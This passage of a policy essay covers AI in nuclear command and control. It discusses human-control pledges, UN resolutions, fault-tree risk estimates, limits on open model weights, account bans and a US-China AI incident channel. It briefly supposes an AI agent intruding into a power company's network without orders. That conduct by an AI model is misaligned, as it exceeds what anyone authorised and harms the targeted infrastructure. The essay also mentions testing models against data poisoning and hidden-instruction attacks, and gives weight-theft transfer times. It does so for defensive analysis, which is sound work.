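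| United Kingdom | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times" (2022) | The weapons in general |
| France | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" (2022, with Britain and the United States) | The decision, the information behind it and the launch |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026, unofficial translation) | Unclear |
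| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States) | The decision |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | The decision |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

The word "informing" matters most for AI because it covers the warning and intelligence work where AI is most likely to be used. The US Congress used narrower wording in its defence law for 2025, which says that AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. That principle doesn't cover how those decisions are informed, so software could write the president's entire briefing without breaking it.

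The Chinese wording in the table comes from a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 16 November 2024. The wording was a political statement, with no definitions and no way to check compliance.

Presidents Trump and Xi appeared to go further in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the principle to conventional war, where many of the routes to miscalculation begin. The Chinese account was vaguer, with the state news agency Xinhua reporting only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge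 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

### The General Assembly resolution

The UN General Assembly addressed the subject on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

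The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored how AI could benefit command systems. The text does mention a benefit of AI, but only for disarmament. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan said the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states manage those systems.

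The resolution also goes further than most of these governments' promises, because it covers whole command systems as well as the decision to launch. Although it uses the word "demands", it is not legally binding, and it does not define human control.

The nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of a human "in the loop". Under the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack a target until an operator has selected and authorised it, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act alone but the operator can stop it. These definitions can be applied to a launch order, but not to a program that summarises intelligence, because such a program selects no target.

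In nuclear command, having a "human in the loop" has historically meant that people verify information from the command systems and deal with technical faults, as well as make the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. A pledge that covers only the launch decision leaves out the other two jobs. Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is fair, though it is also convenient for Moscow.

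### Why a person in the decision is not enough

A person can prevent a war over a wrong warning only by rejecting the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command system gives leaders ten seriously wrong assessments in a decade, and they act on 10% of them. New AI halves the number of wrong assessments to five, but the leaders now trust the system more and have less time to check it, so they act on 30%. The expected number of wrong actions rises from 1 to 1.5, even though the software makes fewer errors and a person still makes every decision.

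None of the pledges limits how readily leaders accept a machine's output. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if they needed AI to keep up with events that AI had sped up. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, warns in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may choose from a list of options that software has written, and that the list may omit the diplomatic ones.

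Human control over nuclear launches rules out a machine that launches on its own, which is worth doing even if no government currently plans to build one. It protects less against deception, since a forged video or phone call works by fooling a person. It does not restrain a leader who understands the situation and wants to use nuclear weapons, and it does not affect who obtains them.

A pledge could do more if it specified what people must be able to see. For example, it could require that officers have the original satellite and radar readings beside any AI score, and that every briefing show which parts a model wrote. Kimball suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks on AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. One version would be a network that gives AI software no way to send orders to launch crews. That would stop the software from ordering a launch, but it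 would not stop a misled president from ordering one.

### Reviews and risk assessments

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of how well a state's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States ordered one around the end of the Cold War, and Congress required another in a law passed in December 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct these reviews and cover AI in them.

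It argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Few people could review systems that use AI, because most builders of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A review every ten years would also miss most changes to software that developers update every few months.

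The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, which also discusses automation bias, proposes a standard test for each use of AI. US Strategic Command, NNSA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would help develop the framework. The tests would measure how often a model invents things, how operators behave when they use it, and how it responds to attacks such as poisoned training data or hidden instructions in its input. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the US arsenal and has no members chosen for their knowledge of AI.

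The memo sensibly recommends stricter scrutiny of AI used for early warning than of models that simulate ageing warheads, although it notes that even those models could leak weapons data. Its weakness is a lack of independence, because Strategic Command would help write the framework, apply it and then use the systems that passed. A fail-safe review by outsiders could check that work, so the two proposals complement each other. Both deal mainly with accidents, and neither would show a government what AI its rival was using.

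### Event trees and fault trees

Civil nuclear regulators have a more exact way to look for possible accidents, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from one failure to its possible causes. If a failure needs two independent causes together, engineers multiply the probabilities of the causes, *a* and *b*. If either cause is enough, the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

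Here is a simple event tree for a false warning, with invented numbers. It compares a design in which the satellites and radars use separate software with one in which they share an AI program.

| Step | Separate software | Shared AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites report an attack that is not happening | Once a year | Once a year |
| Radar wrongly confirms it | 1% | 11% |
| Officers fail to reject it | 10% | 50% |
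| The leader orders a launch | 1% | 1% |
| Mistaken launches | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in about 1,800 years |

The 11% comes from a fault tree. The radar confirms the false attack if the radar fails (1%) or if the shared program repeats the satellites' error (10%), so the chance of a false confirmation is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11%. The officers also do worse in the second design because the two sensors seem to agree.

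The comparison between the designs is more useful than either total. If each of the three percentages in the first design could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from one launch in 100 years to one in 100 million years. The failures are so rare that there are too few cases to narrow that range.

Reactor engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, because they have thousands of years of combined operating experience. Such counts are less useful for an AI program, which may give the same wrong answer every time it meets a certain input, and an enemy can search for that input. People can also leave a possible cause out of a fault tree. Probably no one would have included the moon before 1960, when a US early-warning radar mistook the rising moon for a missile attack.

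The history of the method supports using it to find weak points. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply it to nuclear power on a large scale. Reviewers found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the US regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, and both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island two months later.

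A civil regulator can also refuse a licence to a reactor that fails its tests, but no outside body can stop a military from using a warning system. A military could therefore commission a good fault tree analysis and ignore the results.

### Limits on targets and launch policies

A well-tested warning system would not reassure a leader whose missiles really are vulnerable. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. India said in October 2026 that it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Since 1998, India has also sponsored a yearly UN resolution on the danger of keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert.

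Giving up launch on warning would help with three of the pathways by leaving time to expose a false alarm, correct a misjudgement or talk a frightened leader out of a threat. This is easiest for a state with submarines or other forces that could survive an attack. A promise of no first use requires less of a state, but it is easier to break, and rivals may not believe it.

States could reduce inadvertent escalation by agreeing on places they will not attack. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988 and exchange lists of nuclear installations every January. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and other sites that hold nuclear material, so it would not protect a command post that holds none. Each government has to declare all of its covered installations, but the agreement provides for no inspections to check that the list is complete. A state could still load the list it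 receives into its targeting software, which would prevent at least the mistakes that officers can foresee.

### Keeping nuclear material from non-state groups

The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold enrichment technology to several countries. Unlike the General Assembly's resolution on AI, it is legally binding. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw attempts to obtain them and control the relevant materials through accounting, guards, border checks and export rules. A committee reviews states' reports but cannot punish a state that does little to comply.

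The resolution predates modern AI and covers it only indirectly. Its controls apply to technology covered by treaties or national control lists, which usually don't cover general-purpose chatbots. A group that used a chatbot to design a bomb would be breaking the laws that the resolution requires countries to have, but the company that supplied the chatbot might not be.

In 2024 a UN committee voted 165 to 2 to approve a draft resolution on military AI that named "proliferation to non-State actors" as a risk, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft encouraged voluntary cooperation and created no comparable duties.

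Fissile material is the main barrier for a group, so physical security does more than any control on AI to prevent nuclear terrorism. Accounting alone can miss a theft. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of uranium a year and measures it to within 0.2%, the margin of error is 2 kilograms, which is more than the roughly 1.5 kilograms Smirnov stole at Podolsk. Detectors at the exits and a rule that nobody handles the material alone do not depend on that measurement. Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel removes the weapons-usable uranium altogether.

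An international convention, strengthened by an amendment that took effect in 2016, requires its members to protect nuclear material within their own borders and in transit between countries. It does not cover material for military use, which makes up most of the world's weapon-usable stock.

### Account bans, model weights and open release

AI developers can ban a user whose requests look like weapons work, as Anthropic did with the missile cell in Yemen. A ban is quick and needs no new law. But a banned user can switch to another company's service, and former Boko Haram members reported using six different services.

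Threat sharing is meant to prevent a group caught by one developer from using another developer's model. Suppose each of six developers has a 50% chance of noticing a group, independently of the others. If each acts alone, there is a 98% chance that at least one will miss the group and leave it with a working account. If all six ban any group that one of them notices, the group keeps its access only if all six miss it, a chance of less than 2%.

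Sharing would work less well in practice, because developers would have to recognise people who use different names, and some companies would not take part. A mistaken report could also lock an innocent user out of every service. Several leading developers exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Bans do not affect anyone who runs a model privately.

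Protecting model weights prevents a group from stealing a closed model and doing that with it. A company can limit how many employees have access, require two people to approve any copying and restrict how fast data can leave its computers. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. At 10 megabits a second it would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic announced measures of this kind in 2025. These measures do not help if the company publishes the weights itself.

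The argument for limiting open release is that nobody can recall a downloaded model, even if testers later find that it can guide a drone into a vehicle. Developers could test a model before release, withhold the most dangerous capabilities or publish the weights only after a delay.

Opponents of limits on open weights reply that these models let independent researchers examine them, help people defend their own networks, and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. A limit in one country may also achieve little if developers in another keep publishing weights. The open-weight models in Anthropic's targeting tests were Chinese, so an American limit would not have affected them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them.

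Much of this dispute is about what a new release adds to the models people can already download. A developer could run the same weapons tests on its model and on the best existing open-weight one. If the scores were similar, withholding the new model would hinder researchers and hardly slow an armed group. If only the new model could guide a drone into a moving vehicle, delaying its release would be more useful. The case for limits is weaker for nuclear weapons than for drones, because a group that downloaded the model would still need to obtain uranium.

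### Crisis channels

A crisis channel lets officials correct a misjudgement before anyone acts on it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

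The channel could be most useful when an AI agent does something that nobody ordered:

1. China finds an intruder in the network of a power company and traces it to American servers.
2. Chinese officials report it over the channel.
3. American officials find the company that runs the agent and have it switched off.
4. They send China the agent's instructions and a record of its actions.
5. China checks whether the intrusion has stopped.

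The last two steps give China more evidence than a denial would, but they do not prove innocence, since a government that had ordered the intrusion could fake the records and stop when caught.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an "incident" and who would staff each end of the hotline. Those details matter because China has left an American defence secretary's call unanswered. The two sides could settle them in advance, agree on codes that prove who is calling, and test the line every week. Like other hotlines, it would still do little after a real attack if the victim did not believe its rival.

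Broader talks have made less progress. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi proposed a crisis mechanism for China, Russia and the United States, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. The three presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the statement, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

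### The case that restraint is unverifiable or costly

Sceptics of formal agreements on limits point out that inspectors can count missiles but cannot verify what software does. A state could show inspectors a harmless program and replace it the next day. A rival that thoroughly inspected a nuclear command system would also learn how to attack it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore recommends that states recognise how hard such agreements are to verify, and that they manage the risks through self-imposed limits.

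Restraint may also have drawbacks. A government that kept AI out of early warning might miss a real attack or detect it later, and one that slowed its targeting software might lose a conventional war. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

These objections apply to some measures more than others. A state that keeps its sensors independent is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do, so it has reason to pay for independent sensors even if it cannot verify what those rivals are doing. The same is true of fail-safe reviews and guards on nuclear material. Account bans and protection of model weights also work without a treaty, though they are more effective if more companies take part.

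The objections to limiting AI that finds hidden missiles are much stronger. A promise not to look for a rival's missiles would mainly benefit the rival, which would feel safer only if it believed the promise. It would have little way to check, because the satellites and software that track mobile missile launchers can also track tanks.
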